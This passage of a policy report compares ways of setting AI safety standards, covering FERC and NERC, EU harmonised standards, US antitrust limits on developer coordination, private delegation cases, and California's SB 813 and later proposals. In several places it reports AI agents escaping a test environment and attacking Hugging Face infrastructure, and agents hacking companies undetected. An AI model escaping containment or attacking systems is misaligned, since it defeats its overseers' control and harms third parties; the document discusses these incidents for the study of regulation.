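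The law requires FERC to give due weight to NERC's technical expertise but forbids it to defer to NERC on how a standard affects competition. This division would suit AI well, because developers know more than any agency about running a containment test but should not judge whether the test unfairly burdens their competitors.

FERC can also order NERC to write a standard on a given topic by a deadline. In April 2013, gunmen shot and damaged transformers at a substation in Metcalf, California. In March 2014, FERC ordered a standard on physical security and gave NERC 90 days. NERC filed one after 77 days, and FERC approved it that November but asked for a change. The industry's drafters can evidently work quickly if someone else sets the topic and the deadline. But FERC took almost 11 months after the attack to issue the order, and the companies had no fundamental objection to protecting their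 own equipment.

If NERC's members keep voting down a standard that FERC has ordered, NERC's board can intervene. The board first used this power in August 2024, on a standard for keeping solar and wind farms connected during grid disturbances. After a technical conference and redrafting, the members passed a revised version that October. Because the board can override the ballot, members have less to gain from blocking a standard in the hope that nothing will replace it.

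Once FERC approves a NERC standard, the standard binds every company that owns, runs or uses the high-voltage grid, and penalties can exceed $1 million a day for each violation. FERC will review NERC's proposed rules for AI data centres in the same way.

### What SAFA would lack

According to the law firm Holland & Knight, in July 2026 about 1,200 AI agents escaped from the closed environment where OpenAI was testing them, and hundreds attacked the infrastructure of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. No US agency had the power to give the industry 90 days to write a containment standard, as FERC did for physical security after Metcalf. If SAFA launches without government oversight, its members will decide whether to write one.

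Nobody outside SAFA could reject a standard as too weak, or hear a final appeal from a company that SAFA had treated unfairly. Membership would be voluntary, so a developer that disliked a threshold could leave, and the other members would know this when they voted.

Members of a committee with no overseer also risk antitrust suits. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their direct phone lines to a Texas dealer, without telling him why or giving him a hearing. The Supreme Court allowed his antitrust claim, partly because the SEC had no power to review such orders. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the Court rejected an antitrust claim over fixed commission rates because the SEC actively supervised the rates. Developers who want protection from antitrust suits therefore have a selfish reason to accept a regulator.

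In July 2026, Eastland and Cook reported in *US considers creating Finra-like watchdog to vet advanced AI models* that the Trump administration was considering an independent AI regulator that would report to the SEC, under a plan Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop. The SEC has experience supervising industry bodies but no particular expertise in testing AI models. An overseer needs enough technical staff to recognise a weak test. Otherwise, its approval will give the standard more authority without any added scrutiny. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, argues from the history of finance that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but can't replace public oversight.

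### The European route

EU law sets binding requirements, and a committee's standard offers one optional way to meet them. According to the European Commission, the process starts with a request that specifies which legal requirements the standards should cover. After the committee drafts and publishes the standard, the Commission checks it against the law. If the Commission is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal, and the presumption of conformity begins. A cited standard comes with an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the law.

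The Commission can also refuse to cite a standard or cite only part of it, and a member state or the European Parliament can object to it later. These checks matter legally because the Court of Justice has held since the 1950s that EU institutions can't hand wide discretionary powers to outside bodies. A committee that chooses how much bias is acceptable in a hiring system comes close to exercising such a power.

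Suppose a company that sells software for ranking job applicants follows EN 18286, the quality management standard. If an inspector thinks the company's quality system breaks the AI Act, the inspector has to show why. If the company had designed its own quality system instead, it would have to show that the system met the Act's requirements. The presumption of conformity covers only what the standard covers, so EN 18286 wouldn't help the company in a dispute about biased data.

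For some biometric systems, such as remote face recognition, the benefit is larger. The provider must bring in an outside assessor unless it fully applies the relevant cited standards, in which case it can assess the system itself. The strictness of the standards matters even more here, because the system might go on sale without anyone else having examined it.

Frontier developers can't yet get this presumption of conformity for their general-purpose models. The standards the Commission has requested focus on high-risk systems, and the code of practice for general-purpose models doesn't carry the presumption. Signing the code gives developers a recognised way to explain their compliance, but it doesn't shift the burden of proof.

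### Two rulings by the Court of Justice

The first of two rulings on the legal status of harmonised standards concerned a youth centre in Dublin. The builder, James Elliott Construction, had bought crushed rock from Irish Asphalt to lay under the floors. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building, and repairs cost about €1.5 million. The builder argued that the rock failed an Irish standard based on a harmonised European one.

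In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), the Court of Justice ruled that a harmonised standard is part of EU law once the Commission has cited it. A private body writes the standard, but the Commission requests it, supervises the work and gives the standard legal effect. The Court can therefore interpret harmonised standards, and national courts can ask it to do so. The Commission has since checked draft standards more strictly, a change lawyers widely link to the ruling. These checks may have contributed to the delays at JTC 21, the European AI committee.

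The Court also held that the presumption helps a manufacturer put a product on the market but doesn't settle whether the product meets a contract with a customer. An AI company that followed every cited standard could still lose a lawsuit to a client whose system didn't work as promised.

In the second ruling, *Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know v Commission* (2024), the Court of Justice overturned the Commission's refusal to give two non-profits copies of four harmonised standards, three on toys and one on nickel. The Commission had refused because the standards were under copyright, and a lower court had agreed. The Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in letting people read standards that form part of EU law, since they may need to check whether a product complies.

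The ruling left copyright in standards in place and did not cover every document a committee produces. Unfinished drafts and minutes remain harder to get. But the ruling makes selling standards a less dependable source of income. An AI committee should assume from the start that anyone will be able to read a standard with legal effect, and should fund its work another way. Secret test tasks would need separate treatment, because publishing them would ruin the test.

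### Agreeing on a test or on a slowdown

Competitors who write rules together can also break antitrust law. The US Sherman Act prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements, such as those to fix prices or limit output, as illegal without weighing their effects. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", which weighs the benefits for competition against the harm. A shared test method would normally fall under the rule of reason. An agreement to slow down development could look like a limit on output, and Holland & Knight doubts that a safety motive would make it legal if a court saw it that way.

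| What developers agree to do | Rough antitrust risk in the US |
|---|---|
| Use the same method for a containment test | Low, if other companies can use it too |
| Warn each other about flaws that let models escape | Low, if they share only technical details |
| Use the same pass threshold, and each decide what to do after a failure | Moderate, especially if only outsiders fail |
| Hold back any model that fails | High, unless the hold is short and the test needs it |
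| Limit training or delay all new models | Highest |

The Supreme Court rejected a safety argument of this kind in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had forbidden its members to compete on price because it believed cheap engineering would be dangerous. The Court held that a group can't defend an agreement by arguing that competition itself is harmful.

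David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, disagrees that this rules out a slowdown. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, a French report on the legal debate, he argues that preventing a catastrophe increases output in the long run. He also relies on the doctrine of ancillary restraints, which permits a restriction that a legitimate joint project needs. That doctrine fits a 30-day hold during joint testing quite well, but it fits a general cap on training much less well because it's hard to name the project that needs the cap.

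Developers also have to be careful how they use a test result. In *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* (1961), a gas industry association had refused to approve a company's heater, and gas suppliers then refused to provide gas for it. The Supreme Court let the company sue over the joint refusal. Cloud companies that agreed not to host any model without SAFA's certificate would face a similar claim, but a cloud company that made the same decision independently would face much less legal risk.

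### Partial protection in US statutes

Congress has reduced but not removed the antitrust risk for standards bodies. The Standards Development Organization Advancement Act of 2004 guarantees that courts judge their standards work under the rule of reason. A body that notifies the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) of its work has to pay a successful plaintiff only actual damages, not the usual triple amount. The body has to meet conditions on openness, balance, due process and appeals, so a closed SAFA might not get this benefit too.

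The Act protects the organisation but not the companies that take part. If the steel companies packed the conduit vote today, they would still owe triple the $3.8 million in lost profits, or $11.4 million. A body in ASME's position in the Hydrolevel case could at least avoid the tripling. The protection does not cover exchanging information on prices and costs or agreeing to divide markets, among other things.

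A similar law, the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, covers joint research. Companies that register a joint venture are judged under the rule of reason and, if they lose an antitrust suit, pay single rather than triple damages. Developers could register a venture to build a shared containment test, but that wouldn't protect a separate agreement to delay their models.

### The argument over an exemption

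In his essay of 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei asked for an antitrust waiver so that competing developers could discuss joint limits on the pace of development. Miller's *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis endorsed variations of this proposal within hours. A private lawsuit filed about a week later accuses the companies of coordinating to slow development and so harming paying subscribers (Scripps News, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026).

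FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson was hostile to an exemption and compared the request to "moat-digging", meaning that the companies wanted protection from competitors. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, was more open. According to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*, he suggested that existing law could accommodate safety work and offered a meeting to any lab with a concern.

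Woodward also said that no lab had asked for a meeting, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. But Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reported that AI companies had approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption. The companies may have gone to other officials or contacted the department later.

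Woodward was considering an update to a 2014 policy statement on cybersecurity. That statement reassured companies that they could share technical details of attacks if they left out prices, customers and business plans. It would be a good template for sharing incident reports and warnings about flaws in AI models. It offers little guidance on shared release conditions, because the timing of a release is the kind of business plan that companies were supposed to leave out.

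Companies also lack general guidance on collaborating with competitors. ITIF's *Comments to the Department of Justice and Federal Trade Commission* (2026) explains that the government withdrew its guidelines in December 2024, and that the two agencies asked for advice on replacing them in February 2026. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* found no replacement by July. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for explicit safe harbours for work on AI safety and cybersecurity. Another submission suggested protecting research collaborations with a market share below 25%, according to *The "Safety" Cartel*. That protection probably wouldn't cover a collaboration between the three largest developers.

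Most of the antitrust experts in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but thought guidance would help. Several favoured business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells a company whether it would challenge a specific plan. The experts aren't a representative sample, but their reasoning is sound for a standards committee. A letter could cover SAFA's actual membership rules and tests, while an exemption from Congress would have to anticipate them. A letter's main weakness is that private plaintiffs and state governments could still sue, though courts may find it persuasive.

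A committee that wants to limit its legal risk could work only on tests and reporting formats, keep release plans out of its meetings and have a lawyer attend. If it believes safety requires a joint slowdown, it should ask the government to order one, because companies face much less legal risk when they follow a legal requirement than when they agree on the same limit in private.

### The EU's conditions

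EU competition law is more explicit. Under the Commission's 2023 guidelines, an agreement on a standard normally raises no concern if it meets four conditions:

- any competitor affected by the standard can take part
- the procedure is transparent
- nobody has to comply with the standard
- outsiders can use it on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms

An agreement that fails a condition isn't automatically illegal, but the companies have to analyse its effects. SAFA might not meet the first condition, since its planners don't expect to include Meta at the start. A contract that binds all members conflicts with the third condition, so companies that want an enforceable promise have to accept less certainty that their agreement is legal.

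Competitors must also remain free to do better than the standard. Several carmakers cooperated on technology to clean diesel exhaust and then agreed not to exceed what the law required. The European Commission treated this as a cartel and imposed fines of about $1 billion. In 1969, the US Justice Department had similarly accused carmakers, in a lawsuit, of jointly delaying pollution controls. Those carmakers settled without admitting that they had done so.

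These cases show the risk of writing safety standards as shared upper limits. Three developers are allowed to agree to do at least 200 containment runs, but not to agree on a maximum, even if they want to stop customers from comparing their results. A clause stating that every requirement is a minimum would remove much of this risk.

### Limits on private power

Congress could solve some of these problems by giving an industry body legal authority over all developers, but the US Constitution limits how much power Congress can give a private group. In *Carter v. Carter Coal* (1936), the Supreme Court struck down a law that let the larger coal producers and miners' representatives set working hours for everyone else. Four years later, in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal v. Adkins*, the Court upheld a system in which coal producers proposed minimum prices and a government commission decided on them.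 A private body can therefore help make rules if a public agency makes the final decision.

Courts now disagree about how this applies to enforcement. The main dispute concerns the Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private body that Congress put in charge of doping control and racetrack safety in 2020. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, struck the law down in 2022 because the FTC couldn't overrule the authority's policy choices. Congress then let the FTC change the authority's rules, which satisfied the court on rule-making, but in 2024 the court found that the authority still had too much independent power to enforce them.

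In June 2025 the Supreme Court sent the horse-racing cases back to the lower courts. It had just upheld a telephone subsidy scheme in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, partly because the private company that helped run the scheme was subordinate to a federal agency. According to Mondaq's *HISA Federal Litigation Update*, the Sixth Circuit then upheld the horse-racing law in December 2025, the Fifth Circuit ruled against it again on 11 June 2026, and the Eighth Circuit had yet to decide.

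The June ruling struck down only the enforcement provisions and left the rule-making system in place (Thornton, 2026, *For Second Time in Two Years, Fifth Circuit Rules HISA Enforcement Provisions Are Unconstitutional*). The authority could issue subpoenas, search premises and impose fines, and the FTC could review its actions only afterwards. The court called this "a radical delegation" (quoted in The Racing Biz, *Fifth Circuit strikes down HISA*). The opposing view is that the FTC has enough control because it can write rules that restrict how the authority investigates and punishes people. The disagreement between the courts makes another Supreme Court case fairly likely.

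The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* argues that the authority's directors exercise government power and should be appointed like government officials. The Fifth Circuit rejected this argument because the authority is private. If the Supreme Court accepted it, industry members could no longer choose the directors of a body with binding powers over AI.

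FINRA has run into the same limits. It tried to expel a brokerage, Alpine Securities, through a fast procedure, and the expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC could review it. In *Alpine Securities v. FINRA* (2024), a federal appeals court in Washington held that this was probably unconstitutional, since the firm would have gone out of business before any public official had looked at the case. The court let FINRA's proceedings continue but barred the expulsion until the SEC had a chance to review it. It did not rule that FINRA as a whole is unconstitutional. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025.

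A decision to block a model's release would resemble Alpine's expulsion, because a small developer could run out of money during a three-month appeal even if it eventually won. Congress could let an AI body write and run the tests but leave orders and fines to an agency. Or it could copy the electricity law, under which a penalty from NERC can't take effect until at least 31 days after NERC has reported it to FERC, so that the agency can step in first. A dangerous model might do harm within those 31 days, so the agency would also need the power to order an immediate temporary hold.

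## How standard-setting by states differs

An agency that approves a committee's rules and enforces them could also write the rules itself. Governments already do this for car safety and food additives, and China does it for AI. But officials may know less about the technology than developers do, and the next government can repeal what they write.

### Forms of state standard-setting

| Form | Who decides | What happens without a decision |
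|---|---|---|
| Agency rule | An agency, after public comments | The old rule stays |
| Commission | Several appointed members, by vote | The old rule stays |
| EU common specification | The European Commission, with national governments voting | Companies have to meet the law's general requirements without a detailed text |
| Chinese mandatory national standard | Government departments, using drafts from technical committees | The departments can settle the dispute themselves |
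| Intergovernmental standard | Member states, often with one vote each | Each country keeps its own rule |

In the United States, an agency usually publishes a draft rule and anyone can comment on it. The agency has to answer the significant comments and explain its final decision, but it doesn't need the commenters to agree. People harmed by the rule can then ask a court to strike it down.

The federal government first formally proposed requiring airbags or other automatic protection in cars in 1969. Over about 60 notices, it imposed the requirement, amended it, withdrew it, reimposed it and withdrew it again. Insurers sued over the last withdrawal. In *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court ordered the road-safety agency to reconsider because the agency hadn't explained why it didn't simply require airbags. Congress eventually required them in new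 cars from the 1998 model year.

If a committee of carmakers had dropped the requirement, the insurers would probably have had nobody to appeal to. But industry can influence an agency too. The rule took almost 30 years, partly because carmakers had waged what the Court called "the regulatory equivalent of war" against the airbag.

The EU's common specifications are a fallback for when a standards committee fails. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can write its own text if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline, or deliver standards that depart from the request's terms or don't protect fundamental rights well enough. It must also not have cited a suitable standard or expect to cite one soon. National governments can approve the text with the votes of 55% of countries representing 65% of the population, the same thresholds as in a CEN ballot. A company that follows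 the text gets the same presumption of conformity as one that follows a harmonised standard. Common specifications can also cover general-purpose models, which the standards requested from JTC 21 don't.

The European Commission isn't always faster than a committee. It adopted common specifications for products such as coloured contact lenses and liposuction equipment in December 2022, about 18 months after the legal deadline.

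China reserves mandatory national standards for matters such as health, safety and national security. Government departments lead the work, and technical committees do much of the drafting. The main committee for AI security, TC260, includes officials, research institutes and companies. In 2016 it let Microsoft, Intel, IBM and Cisco take part in drafting, which shows that even a state-run committee can include foreign competitors. TC260 published a draft standard on labelling AI-generated content in September 2024, and the final version became binding in September 2025.

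TC260's documents can matter even without formal legal force. In February 2024 it published a document telling providers of generative AI services to keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Under the document, a model should refuse at least 95% of the questions it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of those it ought to answer. Regulators used the document to decide which services could launch. An auditor can check these numbers easily, but much of what a model has to refuse is political content prohibited by the government, which Chinese citizens can't vote out.

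Members of an intergovernmental body can outvote a country but often can't make it comply. The Codex Alimentarius Commission writes international food standards. In July 2012 it voted on residue limits for ractopamine, a drug that makes pigs and cattle leaner. The limits passed by 69 votes to 67, with one vote per country regardless of population. The EU had opposed them and kept its ban on the drug. The limits still mattered because Codex standards are a benchmark in disputes under world trade rules.

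The International Civil Aviation Organization has a better way to avoid deadlock. Its 36-member council adopts standards by a two-thirds vote, and they take effect unless a majority of all member states object. A country that can't comply has to report how its own rules differ. An AI body could copy this procedure, but a country that hosts a frontier developer might report a difference and keep its own rules.

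### California's SB 813

California considered creating a state commission to write AI standards but enacted something much weaker. SB 813, by state senator Jerry McNerney, began in 2025 as a plan for private bodies to certify AI models. The version in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gave developers civil immunity for harms caused by a certified model. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) records a later version that replaced the immunity with a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care. An injured person could try to rebut that presumption.

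By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists its seven seats:

- a business with more than 100 workers that develops or deploys AI
- a business with fewer than 100 workers that does the same
- an academic with experience in AI safety research
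- a representative of civil society
- a representative of workers
- the president of the state accountancy board, or a delegate
- the Attorney General, or a delegate

Industry would have held two of the seven seats, or 29%, which is within ANSI's one-third limit. But the governor would have appointed the first five members to four-year terms, and those five could have formed a majority on their own. Guarding against capture would therefore have required watching the governor's appointments as well as the developers. The limit of 100 workers was also a poor way to identify small developers, because a company with 90 employees and a lot of computing power could train a frontier model.

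The commission would have written two kinds of standards. Auditors would have used a minimum compliance standard to check whether a model met state law. For frontier models, that standard might have specified how to check that a developer followed its published safety framework. An advanced safety standard would have covered models that substantially exceeded the legal minimum, and could have included something like the containment test. The commission would have had to review all its standards at least once a year. Failing a standard would not by itself have created liability.

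AI safety groups supported this version and technology trade associations opposed it. In August, legislators removed the commission and both kinds of standards. The bill then passed the Assembly by 67 votes to six and the Senate with no votes against, according to LegiScan's *CA SB813* (2026). Seven senators had opposed an earlier version in January. The weaker bill was easier to pass, though it's not possible to tell from the vote counts which change ended those senators' opposition.

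Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires an existing department, the Government Operations Agency, to publish criteria by January 2028 for designating "independent verification organisations", meaning auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so the state decides who is qualified to judge a model but not what makes a model safe. The agency has to review its criteria "regularly", with no annual deadline.

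The law also requires the agency to convene working groups that include AI safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. These groups will be a kind of shared committee inside a state process, but they only advise the agency, which must report their findings to the legislature. The law doesn't limit industry's share of the seats or require the agency to publish members' comments, so most of the problems with seats and drafts could come up here too.

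No developer has to hire one of these organisations. If somebody sues over harm from a model, an audit under a recognised standard is relevant evidence but doesn't decide the case. A company can pay its auditor at market rates, as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result.

### The November 2026 recommendations

Nine days after signing SB 813, California Governor Newsom moved its main deadline forward to 1 May 2027 through *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026). The order cited AI agents that had hacked other companies, sometimes undetected for months. It also directed the agency to consult national experts and recommend stronger laws by 16 November.

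*Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) says the agency's main recommendation on standards was for the state, rather than companies, to set baseline requirements for all AI companies. Companies would need independent testing during training, development and deployment. The state could order an emergency shutdown and limit the use of AI to build more powerful AI.

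California wouldn't write every technical detail itself. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* explains that licensed verification organisations would turn the state's standards into testing procedures and give regulators unredacted findings. For example, the state might require that models can't escape during testing and leave a verifier to choose how many test runs to make. If developers could choose their verifier, they would have a reason to pick one that made 50 runs over one that made 500.

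As a remedy, the report suggests considering whether state officials should assign evaluations to auditors. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* quotes Rif Saurous of METR, who told a state Senate hearing that auditors are "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. The state should also set a minimum number of runs, since assigned auditors could still use very different tests.

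Private drafts might still supply much of the text of a state's standards. The report recommends that state standards refer to national and international ones. Wiblin, who supports the plan, writes in *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI* that the report also cites with approval the work of a group called Guidelight AI Standards. A committee like SAFA could therefore end up writing part of the state's baseline, though the state would choose whether to adopt it.

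None of this was law by early December. *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*, by Saxena, reports that Newsom's administration has drafted legislation and wants it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office. Legislators return on 7 December. According to Wiblin, a law they pass in 2027 would normally take effect in January 2028. An urgency law would take effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses. A law passed in a special session needs only a simple majority but takes effect about three months after the session ends.

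### How the EU steers its committees

California's plan gives private experts a role in a state process, whereas European officials influence private committees. *European standardization in flux*, a study by Hennessy and Mügge that the Journal of Standardisation accepted in January 2026, examines how officials do this for AI.

The study compares CEN and CENELEC with ETSI, the European telecoms standards body, and with the international pair of ISO and IEC. It draws on policy documents, public events and ten research interviews. It distinguishes delegation, in which the EU grants a body authority and can take it away, from orchestration, in which the EU enlists a body that has its own authority. In orchestration, the EU has to rely on persuasion, funding or public support. In practice, the relationships fall between the two.

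The EU can influence standards bodies with hard tools, such as legal conditions and the threat to withdraw authority, and soft ones, such as endorsing their standards, paying for participation or criticising them in public. Hennessy and Mügge found that the EU had interfered in AI standards in ways it admits were exceptional. Officials participated actively in working group discussions, especially about fundamental rights.

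Many interviewees would speak only off the record, so outsiders can't check every claim. But public events support the main finding. A 2022 EU law required the European standards bodies to leave decisions on requests for harmonised standards, and on the standards themselves, to national standards bodies. This change mattered most at ETSI, where companies vote directly. The Commission also addressed its AI request to CEN and CENELEC, not ETSI. A government can therefore change a committee's voting rule or give the work to a different committee.

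Hennessy and Mügge warn that such interference could damage the legitimacy of European standards. If officials settle the difficult questions informally, the public may think independent experts decided them, and nobody will know whom to hold responsible. The Commission could reduce this problem by publishing its comments on each draft, including the changes it asks for.

### US auditing after 2002

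In 2002, the US Congress took the job of writing audit rules for public companies away from the accounting profession, which had written them through a board of its own association. Congress acted after the collapse of Enron and WorldCom, whose auditors had approved false accounts. In 2000, Enron had paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other work.

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of July 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. The SEC appoints its five members, exactly two of whom must be or have been certified public accountants. A compulsory fee, at first charged only to public companies, funds the board. The board inspects audit firms and writes auditing standards, which the SEC must approve. It is legally a private non-profit, but it is much closer to a state body than to a shared committee because the firms it regulates choose none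 of its members.

The standards didn't change immediately when the board took over writing them. In April 2003 the board adopted the profession's existing standards as interim ones, and it was still replacing some of them 20 years later. Its first major standard on auditing companies' internal controls, from 2004, led to complaints about cost, and the board replaced it in 2007.

The board's inspectors found serious deficiencies in 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023 and 39% in 2024. A serious deficiency generally means that the auditor didn't have enough evidence for its opinion. The board deliberately picks many risky audits, so the figures don't represent all audits. They also can't show whether audits improved after 2002, because there are no comparable figures from before then, when firms reviewed each other.

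Better evidence comes from abroad, where some countries let the board inspect their auditors and others refused. Phillip Lamoreaux compared the two groups in *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016) and found that auditors open to inspection were more likely to report serious problems, such as doubts about whether a client would survive. This is a good reason to inspect auditors, but it doesn't show that a state board writes better standards than the profession did.

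The board also had trouble keeping its inspection plans secret. Former employees who had joined the audit firm KPMG, and one employee still at the board, helped the firm learn which audits inspectors would examine. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019 in a settlement that also covered cheating on training exams. Secret AI tests could leak the same way, since developers will want to hire the people who write them. A testing body could require staff to wait a year before joining a developer, and it could retire any tasks they had seen.

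Politics has affected the board too. The SEC removed its chair in 2021 and invited applications for all five seats. In 2025 the House of Representatives voted to abolish the board and move its work to the SEC, but the Senate didn't adopt the proposal.

The case applies only partly to AI. The new board could start from standards the profession had developed over decades, and thousands of experienced auditors worked outside the largest firms. A new AI agency would have far fewer existing standards to build on and fewer independent experts to hire. The case suggests that a state can take over a committee's standards later if the committee has written usable ones and the state has the right to copy them.

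### Power, knowledge and speed

| Point | Shared committee | State |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | Members, or whoever a law or contract names | Every company the law covers |
| Who can remove the decision-makers | Members and their employers | Voters, directly or through elected officials |
| Access to company information | What members agree to share | What the law lets officials demand |
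| Expertise | Mostly developers' own staff | Whoever the government can hire |
| Speed | Depends on agreement | Often fast for orders, slow for detailed rules |
| Reach across borders | Wherever members apply the standard | The state's territory and access to its market |
| Deadlock | The default continues | An agency can decide alone, but a commission can stall |

Voters' control over officials can help or harm safety. In October 2023, President Biden ordered developers to report safety test results for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, in January 2025. A contract among developers would have survived the election, but the public couldn't have strengthened it if it was too weak.

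Courts can also check a state in ways that voters can't. California's proposed shutdown orders would take effect immediately, but a developer could ask a judge to suspend them. A public official would give the order, so the proposal avoids giving government power to a private body. A developer could still argue that it deserved a hearing before the order was given. Wiblin expects challenges over the lack of a hearing, free speech, and California's reach beyond its borders.

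A legal right to information doesn't guarantee honest answers. Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. In a 2021 settlement, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the Federal Aviation Administration about the flight-control software involved in the crashes. Still, the deception exposed the company to criminal charges, whereas a developer that misled a voluntary committee might face nothing worse than expulsion.

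Outside investigators without such powers depend on the help of the company they are investigating. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident used about $400,000 in free credits from OpenAI. The investigation also relied on a model from the same family that had taken part in the attack. The credits don't prove that METR was lenient with OpenAI, but an investigator with a public budget could have continued if the company had objected.

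Governments can hire experts if they make it a priority. The UK recruited senior researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind for its AI Security Institute, which tests frontier models. The institute is evidence that a state can test models well, but it doesn't write binding standards, so it doesn't show whether a state can also regulate well. It also competes for staff with companies that can pay far more.

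States can halt a product much faster than they can write a standard for it. The FAA grounded the 737 MAX three days after the second crash, and the US government froze Anthropic's models overnight in June 2026. Neither decision required a numerical threshold. Requiring airbags took decades because the government had to decide what every carmaker must install and by when.

A large market gives a state influence beyond its borders. For over a decade, China didn't let the US audit board fully inspect Chinese auditors. In 2020, Congress threatened to ban the shares of companies with uninspected auditors from US exchanges, and by December 2022 the board had full access. California could regulate AI models that companies sell there. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although nearly all of that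 pork came from other states. The ruling would help California defend rules on AI models, but a limit on how a company trains a model in Texas would be easier to challenge than a limit on selling it in Los Angeles.

A commission can deadlock as badly as a committee. The US Federal Election Commission has six seats, of which one party can hold no more than three, and needs four votes for most decisions. Between September 2019 and December 2020, it had enough members to make those decisions for only about a month. An AI commission should therefore have an odd number of seats and temporary replacements for members who leave.

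### Amodei, the developers and Sanders

Dario Amodei argued for a state regulator in a June 2026 essay, which the Assembly committee quotes. He wants AI regulation modelled on agencies like the FAA. A qualified third party would test models above a computing threshold for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain*, the agency would have this power from its first day.

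Anthropic's accompanying framework would give evaluators access to a developer's most capable models and its unredacted risk report. The evaluators would publish their own review and say where they disagreed with the developer. They would not be allowed to have a financial interest in the company.

The best argument for an FAA-style regulator for AI is that the people at risk from a dangerous model haven't agreed to the risk. Airlines can't vote to keep flying an aircraft that the FAA has grounded, and it's hard to see why AI developers should have more freedom with a model that could help someone build a weapon. But even with decades of crash data, aviation regulators still rely on private committees. The main standard for aircraft software, DO-178C, comes from RTCA, a private body whose committees include manufacturers. The FAA recognises DO-178C as an acceptable way to meet its rules.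 An AI regulator would probably need a shared committee too.

This may be why Anthropic can ask for a federal agency while also helping to plan SAFA. In *Developers push for industry-led EU safety rules for frontier AI*, Borak (2026) reports Google DeepMind and Anthropic's argument that fast-changing industry practices, developed alongside government oversight, could reduce cyber risks and prevent a race to the bottom. Hassabis's proposal for an industry-funded body under federal oversight fits this approach.

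Developers can make a strong practical case for writing standards themselves. They have the models, the computing power and most of the people who know how to test the models, and they could start next month without waiting for Congress. A law might also lock in a bad test before anyone understands the risk. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026) describes a similar reason for SB 53, which lets companies design their own risk practices while the state checks their claims and gathers evidence for later laws. These arguments support a large role for developers in designing tests much more strongly than they support letting developers act without an overseer.

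Axios reports that Sam Altman has proposed a US-led international forum that would certify countries, companies and safety standards. Countries that complied would get access to frontier models and markets. This could spread standards quickly, but other countries might see it as American control over who gets to use AI.

The best argument for the binding international rules that Bernie Sanders wants is that a model trained in California can harm people in Kenya, who have no seat at SAFA and no vote in American elections. A treaty could at least give their government a say. It would also stop a developer from escaping a strict rule by moving to a country without one.

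The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, shows that binding rules can work and keep up with new evidence. Its members can tighten the timetable for chemicals it already covers by a two-thirds vote that includes majorities of both developed and developing countries. The change binds every member, including those that voted against it. Technical panels, which include industry experts, advise on what is feasible. The treaty also restricts trade in these chemicals with countries that don't join.

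AI resembles the chemicals case in one useful way, because only a few companies build frontier models. But chemical companies could sell substitutes, while a developer that accepts a limit on capability has nothing equivalent to sell. Governments also want powerful AI for military use, and a model's capability is harder for inspectors to measure than a shipment of chemicals. A treaty on incident reports or test methods would be a more realistic start than one that limits training.

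### Disagreements about facts and legitimacy

Some of these disputes are about what would happen, so evidence could narrow them:

| Factual question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|
| Can an agency hire enough capable testers? | Whether its tests find dangers that developers missed |
| Do developers write weaker tests than states? | Results for the same models on both tests |
| Do strict rules favour the largest companies? | Compliance costs by company size |
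| Would developers leave a state with strict rules? | Where they put staff and release models after a law passes |

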